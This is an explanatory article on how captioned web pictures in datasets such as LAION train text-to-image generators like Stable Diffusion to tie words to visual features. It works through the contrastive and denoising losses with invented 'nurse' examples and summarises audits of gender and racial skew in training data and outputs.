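# How image-text pairs teach text-to-image generators to link words with visual features, and how biases in the pairs reach the generated pictures

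## What image-text pairs are and how a generator is built from them

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a new picture. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" specifies an occupation and a medium, but the picture must also show a person who looks like a man or a woman, of some age and skin tone, in scrubs or in a white dress and cap, on a ward or against a plain wall. Researchers call a prompt that leaves such details open underspecified. The generator fills in the missing details based on what it learned in training from hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned pictures.

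People generate 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the nurses in these images are mostly young women and the engineers mostly men, the cause could be the training pictures, the text paired with them, the way the generator learns from both, or settings that apply only when it runs. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of what the training data look like and what the software does with them.

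The figures in generated pictures have no gender or race, so any count of "women" or another group shows how many figures a classifier, or sometimes a human rater, judged to look that way. Counts for the training photographs also rest on appearance, because nobody asked the people in them their gender or race.

### Image-text pairs

An image-text pair is a training example made up of an image and the text that accompanies it. Researchers call the text a caption, even when it doesn't read like one. In the large public collections, most captions began as alt text, an HTML attribute that holds a written substitute for an image. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index a page. The people who wrote it were writing for shoppers, search rankings or the readers of a particular article, and they rarely tried to describe everything in the image.

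*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) prints a few captions drawn at random from the dataset of the same name. One is "BMW-M2-M-Performance-Dekor-Long-Beach-Blue-05". Another, "Blue Beach Umbrellas, Point Of Rocks, Crescent Beach, Siesta Key -Spiral Notebook", looks like a shop listing for stationery. Captions that name an occupation are a bit closer to ordinary description. For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) searched the same dataset for 62 occupations. The captions they quote include "Jo Anne Young Art Teacher" and "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic inspecting a CV joint on a car".

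The mechanic's caption states her gender and approximate age. The art teacher's caption gives a name and a job, while the face, clothes, room and light appear only in the photograph. A model trained on that pair receives the word "teacher" together with all of those features, and nothing indicates which of them are related to teaching.

Paid annotators can also write the captions, as they did for the dataset MS-COCO, but writing them by hand limited the dataset to about 330,000 pairs. More recently, developers have had other AI models write them. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) show a botanical diagram whose alt text was "31.3 A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves". One of their captioning models described the same picture as a plant with a pink flower and green leaves, a root system in cross-section, and a list of printed labels.

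### How LAION came together

Much of the research that traces skews in generated pictures back to data relies on LAION, a family of public datasets. A volunteer community of the same name assembled them because the companies in the field kept theirs private. OpenAI's CLIP model, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), prompted the effort. CLIP places images and texts in a shared numerical space, so that a photo of a dog lands near the words "a dog". OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company found them by searching for text that matched roughly 500,000 queries, took up to 20,000 pairs per query, and never released the collection. OpenAI did release the trained model, which LAION's volunteers used to build a substitute for the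 data.

*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 413 million unique image-text pairs built from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of around three billion web pages about once a month. The researchers' software found image tags with alt text and downloaded the images. It discarded duplicates and any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. CLIP then turned each remaining image and its alt text into two lists of numbers, and the software kept the pair only if the lists pointed in sufficiently similar directions, a measure called cosine similarity. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.3 after looking at examples.

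LAION-5B followed a year later with a slightly looser cut-off, 0.28 for English and 0.26 for everything else. Filtering still removed about nine tenths of some 50 billion candidates. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs include 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify, often because the text was only the name of a product or place. LAION publishes links and captions rather than images, along with tools for searching them, and this openness makes the dataset so useful for studying bias. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended it for academic research only.

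*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) mentions an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in the collection. It also reports that the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material led LAION to release a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs.

Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in most tracing studies, was trained unevenly on LAION's English part and subsets of the wider collection. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the research group that published the model, lists 237,000 training steps on the English part at 2,048 pairs per step, or about 485 million pairs, roughly a fifth of that part's 2.32 billion. Another 194,000 steps used a high-resolution subset of 170 million images, enough to cover each more than twice. Later versions trained further on pictures that a scoring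 model rated as attractive. A count of who appears in LAION's English part therefore describes the pool the generator drew on but only approximates the pairs it was trained on. The developers warned that because the captions are mostly English, "white and western cultures are often set as the default".

### The parts of a generator

The first version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a convenient example because its parts are public and later systems still resemble it. It follows the design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

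A prompt goes first to the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers for "nurse" depend on the other words in the prompt and on how people used the word in the encoder's training data. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of a CLIP model and passes along the embeddings of all the tokens instead of one summary of the whole prompt.

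Pictures are also encoded, by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them. It shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, 48 times fewer numbers than the original. The model does all its drawing on this small grid, so training and running it take much less computation, and the autoencoder expands the result into pixels at the end. The compression loses some detail. In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) argue that the lost detail may include features of people who are rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones. This is plausible, but they cite no measurement of the effect.

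The denoising network generates the picture. During training, software adds random noise to a compressed picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable is left. The network then estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the caption's embeddings, and the software adjusts the network's weights slightly in response to each error.

Text influences the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each cell of the half-finished grid holds numbers that describe what is forming there. For each cell, a cross-attention layer compares those numbers with the embedding of every token in the prompt and gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to one. A cell where a face is forming might put most of its weight on "nurse" and very little on "photo". The cell then takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. Several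 layers do this at every step, recomputing the weights as the picture changes. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between text and image, in which every word can have some influence on every region.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up the weights that a single word received and laid the total over the finished picture as a heat map. To check the maps, they tested how well those for nouns outlined the objects in question, and they had people rate the maps for all parts of speech. They found that descriptive adjectives spread too broadly over the picture. This suggests that in pictures of people, a word like "nurse" can influence the hair, the skin or the room as well as the uniform, since nothing in the mechanism confines it to one area. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that the maps are not true outlines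 of objects. They also don't explain why a face looks the way it does, since they show only where a word carried weight.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from a grid of random noise. The denoising network uses the prompt's embeddings to estimate the noise, and the software removes some of it. This cycle repeats (50 times in CompVis's own evaluations), with the embeddings supplied each time. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly each step pushes towards the prompt. A different random start gives a different picture, so one run of "a photo of a nurse" may produce a young woman and the next a middle-aged man. A single image therefore gives almost no information about bias, and auditors need many. Seshadri and colleagues generated 124,000 pictures, 500 for every combination of 62 occupations and four wordings.

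### Two routes for an association

Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP's existing text encoder and kept it fixed while they trained the denoising network. A link between "nurse" and women can therefore come from the text embedding, which reflects OpenAI's 400 million pairs, or from the denoising network's response to that embedding, which reflects LAION's pairs.

Smith and colleagues call the frozen encoder the first entry point for bias and write that if it ties "doctor" mainly to men, generation is restricted before it starts. That seems too strong, because the denoising network learns separately what to draw for a given embedding. If its training pictures showed women and men equally often beside the word "doctor", it could learn to draw both, whatever else the embedding resembles. Measuring how much the encoder and the denoising network each contribute requires an experiment that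 changes one and keeps the other fixed.

Researchers can search LAION for the source of an association, but they can't search CLIP's training data. CLIP was also used to select the pairs in LAION, so its private training data influenced what the public dataset contains. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that the resulting bias "cannot be trivially assessed". Counting how often an association appears may also depend on CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues used it to label perceived gender in both training and generated images, keeping only those where the label had a probability of at least 0.9.

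### What has changed since Stable Diffusion

Generators from 2025 and 2026 keep this general outline but replace most of the parts. Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, an older design that works mainly on neighbouring patches of an image. Aubin and colleagues describe a move from U-Nets to transformers, the architecture behind language models, and more recently to unified models that handle both text and images. Some of these unified models produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces words.

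The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a good example of the newer diffusion designs. The model's text encoder, again frozen, is Qwen3-VL, a language model that can also read images. Prompts can be up to about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 77 for the standard CLIP encoder. The transformer processes text and image together, so words and picture regions influence each other inside the same layers, without a separate cross-attention step.

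*Lens* (2026) also uses a language model, GPT-OSS, as its text encoder, and adds a module before it that rewrites vague requests as detailed prompts. If the module turned "a photo of a nurse" into a paragraph about a woman in her thirties in blue scrubs, the text would specify her gender before image generation began. The explanation for her gender would then lie in the language model's training rather than in any image-text pair.

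Developers have also become less open about data. The Qwen report sorts its training pictures into categories such as portraits, landscapes and posters without naming their sources. It also describes later stages of training, including fine-tuning on selected images and reinforcement learning from human feedback, either of which could change who appears in the generated pictures. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), whose model predicts images as discrete codes, gives more detail about its data, listing about 326 million web pairs from named public collections and 48 million synthetic images from another generator, Z-Image. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes developers collecting the output of closed systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, to train new ones, so one generator's tendencies can pass directly to the next.

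LAION is still in use, though. The MONET dataset contains 103.8 million pairs, and 46.3 million of its images come from LAION but are paired with different text. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) also uses LAION images, and replaces their alt text with machine-written captions that average about 200 tokens.

To trace a skew to its source, outside researchers need a generator they can run and training data they can search. Few recent systems offer both, so researchers keep using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues still used version 1.5 for their audit in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (September 2026). Aubin and colleagues have trained a generator on MONET alone, and the generator and its training data together might make a more modern test bed.

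Smith and colleagues hold that the sources of bias are "structurally identical" in diffusion models and in flow-matching models, a closely related newer type. This is reasonable as a claim about where bias can enter, since a text encoder and an image network still learn from captioned pictures. But the bias measurements on Stable Diffusion come from a model with a CLIP encoder and short, messy alt text, and there is no good reason to expect the same percentages from a model with 200-token captions and a prompt rewriter.

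### Four meanings of "bias"

Papers on this subject use "bias" for several different measurements, and they do not always keep them apart.

"Bias" often means uneven representation, where some groups appear more than others across many pictures generated from a neutral prompt. Seshadri and colleagues treat any departure from an even split between perceived men and women as bias. The even split is a baseline for measurement and does not establish whether equal numbers are the right outcome for every occupation. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse measuring a disparity with judging it unfair.

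Stereotyped association is a link between a group and a role, trait, setting or visual cue that was not in the prompt. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned features. Head counts can miss this bias, because a generator could show equal numbers of male and female doctors and still place the men in operating theatres and the women at children's bedsides.

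Bias amplification is how much more skewed a generator's outputs are than its training data. Seshadri and colleagues compared LAION images whose captions mentioned engineers with Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers. In the LAION images, 25% of the people looked female, compared with 10% in the generated pictures. The outputs are 40 percentage points from an even split and the training data is 25 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points. This result depends heavily on which pairs are included. Among captions that, like the prompts, gave no explicit sign of gender, the training figure was also about 10%, and the amplification for engineers disappeared.

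Departure from real-world statistics is measured against an outside source, such as a census or the employment figures of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is easy to confuse with amplification, which is measured against the training data, and Rahman and colleagues mention both in a single sentence. But a generator can match one benchmark and miss the other. Suppose women hold 40% of the jobs in some occupation and appear in 20% of the training pictures that name it. A generator that shows women 20% of the time matches its training data, so it amplifies nothing, but it falls 20 percentage points short of the workforce. One that shows them 40% of the time matches the workforce but differs from its training data by the same amount.

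## Why training on pairs ties visual features to words

Stable Diffusion's text encoder and denoising network learned in separate training runs. Each run reduced a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. The two networks predict different things, but both losses depend only on which pictures and captions occur together, and how often.

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 image-text pairs, and 1,000 of the captions include the word "nurse". Of the 1,000 photographs with those captions, 900 show someone who looks like a woman and 100 show someone who looks like a man. Blue scrubs appear in 800 of the 1,000, and a hospital appears in 700.

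### The contrastive loss

CLIP's image network turns an image x into a list of numbers, and its text network does the same for a text y. The similarity g(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the two lists divided by the temperature, a number that training also adjusts.

Training uses a batch of N pairs at a time. For each image, the model has to pick the right caption out of the N in the batch, and for each caption it has to pick the right image. The loss, as set out by Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, is

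L = −(1/2N) · Σᵢ [ ln( exp g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp g(xᵢ, yₖ) ) + ln( exp g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp g(xₖ, yᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The negative logarithm of each probability is zero when the right answer has a probability of 1, and it rises steeply as that probability approaches zero.

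A batch of four pairs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a half-trained model gives these similarities:

| Image | "Nurse on the night shift" | "Site engineer" | "Dog on a beach" | "Tomato soup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in scrubs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Man in a hard hat | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the woman in scrubs, the exponentials of the four similarities are 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 1. The right caption gets a probability of 20.1/29.5, or 68%, and the penalty is −ln 0.68, or 0.38. The right caption gets 81% for the man in the hard hat (a penalty of 0.21) and 87% for both the dog and the soup (0.14 each). Going down the columns instead of along the rows gives the same four penalties in a different order, so the loss for the batch is their average, 0.22. A model that assigned every picture and caption the same similarity would have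 a loss of ln 4, or 1.39.

The wrong match that adds most to the loss is the 2 in the first row, where the picture of the nurse scores too high as a match for "Site engineer". The model could lower that number by using the scrubs and the hard hat, or by using the faces, because in this batch the nurse looks like a woman and the engineer like a man. Each training step adjusts the weights to favour any feature that separates the right pairs from the wrong ones, including perceived gender. The adjustments based on gender would roughly cancel out if other batches showed male nurses and female engineers just as often, but 900 of the 1,000 nurses are women, so the link between gender and job remains.

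### Pointwise mutual information

Suppose one of N pictures came with caption y and the others are random draws from the whole collection. Let p(x) be how common picture x is overall and p(x | y) how common it is among pictures with caption y. By Bayes' rule, the probability that picture xᵢ is the one that came with y is p(xᵢ | y)/p(xᵢ), divided by the sum of the same ratio over all N pictures. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these, which requires the similarity g(x, y) to make exp g(x, y) proportional to p(x | y)/p(x).

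Matching in one direction leaves some freedom, since adding the same amount to all of one caption's similarities changes nothing when the model is choosing between pictures. Matching in the other direction removes that freedom, apart from a single constant. The ideal similarity is then

g(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the text. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if captions were shuffled at random among the pictures. PMI is zero when these rates are equal, positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they do so less often.

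The number of wrong answers in the batch doesn't affect this solution, as *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) showed when it introduced the one-directional version of the loss. A variant that classifies each pair separately as a match or a mismatch also has PMI as its optimum, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024).

PMI applies to whole pictures, but averaging the ratio over all pictures that show some feature gives that feature's share among "nurse" pairs divided by its share in the whole collection. A few more invented numbers are enough to work this out:

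| Feature | Share of "nurse" pairs | Share of all pairs | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue scrubs | 80% | 1.6% | 50 | 3.9 |
| Hospital | 70% | 3.5% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Woman | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1.1 |
| Man | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | −1.1 |

In the invented collection, more of the nurse pictures show women than show scrubs, but the word "nurse" is much more strongly associated with scrubs because they are rare in the other pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP with 32,768 pairs per batch, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A batch of that size from the invented collection would contain about 9,800 pictures of women but only about 520 of people in scrubs, so looking for scrubs narrows the search for the right picture much further than looking for women does.

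The encoder also uses all of a picture's features together, and some may add no information to the others. The collection has 1,600 pictures of people in scrubs. Half show nurses, 720 women and 80 men, and the other half show surgeons, vets and dentists. If the second half also had 720 women and 80 men, half the women in scrubs and half the men would have "nurse" captions, so gender would not help predict the word once the encoder had detected the scrubs. If the second half had 300 women and 500 men, 71% of the women in scrubs would be nurses and only 14% of the men, so gender would help a lot.

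This qualifies a result in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025), which proves, under assumptions about how pairs arise, that ideal encoders isolate the hidden factors that an image and its text share. Embeddings may still encode gender when captions leave it unstated. In a head-and-shoulders portrait with no uniform, for example, perceived gender may be one of the few clues to the person's occupation. Gender could drop out of the embeddings if the rest of the picture already carried all the available information about the occupation.

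Real encoders probably don't reach the ideal. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, while cosine similarity has a limited range, and argues that useful representations don't need to capture PMI at all. Uesaka and colleagues add that training may get stuck before reaching the optimum and that a simple product of two embeddings may be too limited a measure.

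Stuart and Wolf (2026) answer part of this objection in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They prove that CLIP's design, with two separate encoders and an adjustable temperature, can approximate any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as one likes. They deliberately leave out the limits that finite data and imperfect training place on real models. For questions of bias, the direction of an association matters more than its exact value, and even a rough approximation of PMI would link "nurse" with women in this collection.

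### From the text encoder to the generator

In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that encoders whose contrastive loss is close to the minimum are approximately sufficient, meaning they keep nearly all the information that one half of a pair carries about the other. They apply this result to diffusion models that generate images from text.

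If the encoder were fully sufficient, replacing a caption with its embedding would lose nothing, and a perfectly trained denoising network would reflect its own training pairs, regardless of any skew CLIP had picked up from OpenAI's pairs. CLIP's associations could still matter if the encoder isn't fully sufficient, for instance if it gives "nurse" and "female nurse" nearly the same embedding. A theorem about biased text embeddings comes up later with the retraining experiments. The result also fits Stable Diffusion only loosely, because the contrastive loss compares one summary list per caption, whereas the generator receives the embeddings of all the tokens.

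### The denoising loss

The denoising network's task in training is to estimate the noise that software has added to a picture x. For a noise level t and a random noise pattern ε, the noisy picture is

xₜ = m · x + σ · ε

At low noise levels m is close to one and σ close to zero, and at high levels it is the other way round. If f(xₜ, t, y) is the network's estimate for a picture with caption y, the loss is the average squared error over all pairs, noise levels and noise patterns:

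L = E ‖ ε − f(xₜ, t, y) ‖²

In Stable Diffusion, x is the compressed picture, and y enters through the text encoder. Rombach and colleagues originally trained their own text encoder together with the denoising network on this loss, so the model could learn the link between words and pictures from a single set of pairs.

A noisy picture rarely reveals exactly what lay underneath. Many originals, each with a different noise pattern, could have produced it. The single guess with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the possibilities, so the ideal network returns

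f*(xₜ, t, y) = E[ ε | xₜ, y ]

This is the average noise given the noisy picture and the caption. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the version without a caption and shows that guessing the clean picture is an equivalent task, whose answer is the average clean picture. The same argument holds for each caption separately. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) extends it to the other common training targets, including the one used in flow matching, so this part of the theory also applies to newer generators.

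A simplified example shows how the proportions in the data affect the best guess. Each nurse picture is represented by one number, +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and 90% of the pictures show women. When noise hides the picture completely, the guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, with an error of 0.36. Always guessing +1 would be right nine times out of ten, but its average squared error would be higher, at 0.40, because the rare misses are large.

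### Why the generator doesn't draw the average

A picture at 0.8 would be a blur of many women and a few men, and early estimates from a diffusion model are indeed blurry. The generator then keeps removing noise, and each step leaves fewer possible originals.

Suppose the toy picture is at a stage where m is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. If the current value is +0.8, the original was almost certainly a woman (99.7%). If it is −0.8, where a picture of a man would lie with zero noise, there is still about a 20% chance that the original was a woman, because women were nine times as common to begin with. The average over the possible originals is then about −0.6, and the following steps will usually end at −1. So the 9-to-1 ratio affects the estimate at every step, most strongly when the noise is heavy.

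In the mathematics, these estimates give the generator a direction. The score of a noisy picture is the direction in which a small change would raise its probability fastest, given the caption. It equals the ideal noise estimate with its sign reversed, divided by σ:

∇ ln p(xₜ | y) = −E[ ε | xₜ, y ] / σ

*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) gives this conversion between noise and score. *Drift Estimation for Stochastic Differential Equations with Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) expresses the conditional score in terms of the average clean picture instead, the form the toy uses.

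*Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Batzolis, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing proof that the training loss leads to the right score, even though p(xₜ | y) doesn't appear in the loss. The practical loss has the same minimiser as a loss that compares the network directly with the true conditional score, and under technical conditions the estimate converges to that score as the training sample grows. Running the noising process backwards with the true score then produces samples from p(x | y). In the paper, y was another image, such as a low-resolution version of the target, but the proof only requires that x and y come in pairs, so it also applies to captions.

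In the toy example, this means 90% of runs end at +1. If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, these are exactly the runs that start above −1.28, since 90% of a standard bell curve lies above that value.

### What a perfect fit predicts

For a visible attribute a, such as perceived gender, the ideal distribution of pictures splits into parts:

p(x | y) = Σₐ p(a | y) · p(x | a, y)

The first factor is how often each attribute appears with the caption, and the second is what the pictures look like when it does. If we treat all 1,000 nurse pairs as having the same caption, this becomes 0.9 times the distribution of pictures of female nurses plus 0.1 times that of male nurses. The generator behaves as if it first picked an attribute at random with those probabilities and then picked a picture with that attribute, although it has no separate step for choosing the attribute.

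An ideal generator would therefore show women in 90% of its nurse pictures, blue scrubs in 80% and a hospital in 70%. It would also reproduce combinations. If 90 of the 900 women and none of the men wore a white dress and cap, a tenth of the generated women and none of the generated men would wear them. Counts would still vary by chance, so a set of 100 pictures would usually include about 84 to 96 women.

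Such a generator would not be expected to show women 97% of the time. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) also starts from the premise that a model trained to fit the data distribution should replicate its biases, and looks for the causes of amplification in how people sample from the trained model. The theory assumes plain sampling, but most generators use guidance, which changes the distribution they draw from (a later section gives the formula).

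The denoising network is predicted to reproduce p(a | y), the probability of attribute a given caption y, which differs from the word–attribute association that CLIP learns. Suppose 90% of the 100,000 pictures showed women, with the same share for every caption. The PMI between "nurse" and women would be zero, so the encoder would learn no association between them. The denoising network would still draw women 90% of the time. Balancing the associations in a text encoder therefore wouldn't by itself balance the generated pictures.

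It also matters which captions y stands for. People often mention an attribute when it surprises them. Suppose 60 of the 100 men have captions that say "male nurse", while only 18 of the 900 women have captions that say "female nurse". That leaves 882 women and 40 men whose captions don't mention gender, so 96% of this group are women. A generator that answered "a photo of a nurse" with 96% women would match this group, although it would look biased compared with the full set of 1,000, which is 90% women. The engineers in the previous section fit this pattern, since their apparent amplification disappeared among captions with no explicit sign of gender.

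Many real captions are unique, which complicates this further. A network can't estimate p(x | y) for a caption that appears only once, and a user's prompt may match no training caption. The network has to pool pairs whose captions it represents as similar. If it groups nurses with carers and midwives, pictures of carers and midwives will also affect how it depicts nurses. The theory specifies the correct output distribution when the data distribution is known, but it doesn't determine how a network generalises between captions, so there is no single skew in the data that a real generator must reproduce.

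### Features that define a nurse and features that accompany nurses

People know that a nurse can be a man, wear green or stand in a car park, and that a waitress is by definition a woman. Neither loss contains this knowledge. One word might mean "a woman who does this job", while another names a job that happens to be done mostly by women. If both words were paired with identical sets of pictures, every term in each loss would be the same for both words, and so would the ideal solution. More pairs of the same kind would only make the estimates more precise.

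The contrastive loss ranks features by how well they help to tell captions apart. In the invented collection, scrubs rank above gender because they are rare in the other pictures, even though both are incidental to being a nurse. The denoising loss is less selective because every part of the picture contributes to the squared error. The network therefore has to learn what usually appears in the whole picture, including the wall behind the nurse.

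Captions that name the attribute are one kind of data that would help to separate these features. With enough pairs for "male nurse" and "female nurse", the network can learn which visual differences go with "male" and "female", and users can then choose between them in the prompt. This doesn't necessarily change what the network draws for "nurse" alone. If some captions still leave gender out, the pictures for that prompt follow the proportions of men and women in those pairs. If every caption named gender, "nurse" alone would be unlike any prompt in training, and the loss wouldn't determine what to draw. Long machine-written captions may move datasets towards this situation, at least for clothes and settings, which they tend to describe.

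The second is pairs in which the attribute varies independently of the word. With 500 women and 500 men among the nurses, each group's share of the nurse pictures would be the same multiple of its share of the whole collection (0.5/0.3, or 1.7), so "nurse" would no longer be tied more closely to one gender than the other. An ideal generator would draw equal numbers of each. Every picture would still have to show someone, and the generator would learn a 50–50 split as faithfully as it learned a 90–10 split, without learning that the caption leaves gender open.

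The pairs have to be balanced in how features combine, as well as in their totals. If all 500 men stood in operating theatres and all 500 women sat at bedsides, the generator would reproduce that pattern. And if every nurse wore scrubs, nothing in the nurse pairs would show that scrubs are optional.

### Learning from imbalanced data

Real networks' limited capacity, data and training time can affect common and rare groups differently. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, analyse this for diffusion models. To get exact results, they replace the usual network with a simpler one whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. Each class in their data is a cloud of points with its own centre, spread and share of the sample.

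One of their results concerns the noise level at which the model can first detect the centre of each class, as generation runs from high noise to low. If every class has a fixed share of the data, such as 70% and 30%, all the centres become detectable at about the same time, t = ½ ln N, where N is how many numbers make up a picture. A class whose share is as small as N to the power −a becomes detectable later in the process, when less noise is left, at t = ½(1 − a) ln N. For N = 10,000 and a class with 1% of the data (a = ½), that means a noise time of 2.3 instead of 4.6, ignoring constant terms.

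This result may not apply to the 10% of nurses who are men. It concerns "strong" imbalance, where a group's share shrinks as pictures get larger, and a fixed 10% counts as weak. In a real model of fixed size, no sharp line separates strong from weak imbalance, so the theory is more informative about very rare groups than about moderately outnumbered ones.

Nicoletti and colleagues also study the order in which a model learns classes during training. The spread of a class matters most, with varied classes learned before uniform ones. The position of the class centre and the class's share of the data come second, though a strong enough imbalance can reverse the order. When a class is scarce, the model takes longer to handle new examples of it well but starts copying its training examples sooner. Changing the proportions of two classes to bring them closer together on one of these timings moves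 them further apart on the other.

They checked part of this on Fashion MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They paired sneakers, the least varied class, with each of the nine others and trained standard diffusion models on sets of 8,000 pictures, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were sneakers. At 32 points in each training run, they generated 500 pictures and counted the copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

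The more varied the partner class was, the earlier the models tended to copy it relative to sneakers, and raising its share generally narrowed the gap, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about when a small model memorises its training data. The experiment doesn't measure whether the rare class turns up less often than it should, and neither the models nor the theory include text prompts or guidance. For nurses, the analysis suggests that a generator might draw men badly, or copy the few photographs of them it was trained on, even if it draws them at roughly the right rate.

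*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a theory of amplification, but for models that predict labels instead of generating pictures. The paper splits the training loss into a majority part and a much smaller minority part. A "stereotypical" predictor fits the majority part alone, while a "representative" one fits the total. The paper proves that under strong imbalance, every stereotypical solution has a representative one close by. Over most of the space of possible weights, a training step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss, so training can approach the stereotypical solution first and then take a long time to cover the short distance to the representative one.

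In one experiment, an image classifier trained first on the majority alone and then on all the data, about 3% of which was the minority. It needed another 469 passes through the data on average to reach the representative solution, although its weights changed by only 0.6%. Another experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with one class cut from 5,000 pictures to 50. For about 60 passes, a standard network got almost none of that class right. It needed 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall. The extra training fell to 164% with 500 pictures in the small class and to zero with 4,000. Larger networks tended to need less extra training, but still needed some.

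Since the denoising loss is also a sum over training examples, a large majority can dominate its training steps in the same way. A generator that had learned only the majority of its nurse pictures would amplify the bias by drawing women every time. But the theorems are about classifiers, where every picture has a correct label, and they don't cover a generator that has to get a proportion right for "nurse". The error could also go in the other direction. In the one-number toy, a network whose guess starts at 0 and rises towards 0.8 passes through guesses that are less skewed than the data, so stopping it early would, if anything, produce too many men.

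## Audits of training data: who appears, and beside which words

The previous section used made-up proportions for its nurse collection. To find the proportions in a real dataset, researchers have to work out who appears in hundreds of millions of web pictures and which words accompany them. Early audits searched captions or labelled small samples. A 2025 audit labelled the people in nine tenths of LAION-400M.

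### Early audits

Soon after LAION-400M came out, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into its public search page. Searches for words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned pornography. The page used CLIP to find matching pictures, and the results could have reflected CLIP's associations as well as the dataset's contents, so the researchers also searched the captions directly. Of the 37,769 captions with the word "Latina", 28% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the web address. The figure was 34% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16% for "nun".

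LAION's safety tags marked most of the flagged "Desi" pairs (9,327 of 11,782) as unlikely to be pornographic. Birhane and her co-authors took this as a sign that the tags were unreliable, but their word list may also have been too broad. "Hot" has innocent uses, and if the software matched strings of letters instead of whole words, it would also have counted "photo" and "hotel". The percentages are therefore rough, but the search results leave little doubt that the dataset contained a lot of pornography linked to ordinary words for women.

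In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the captions of LAION-400M with those of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one through a language model trained to detect misogyny and racism. It rated 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset as probably hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of those from the larger one.

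The reported increase of nearly 12% is cautious because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's. The central estimates differ by 15%. The larger dataset, LAION-2B-en, has about one more such caption in every 2,200, but its overall rate implies some 8 million of them.

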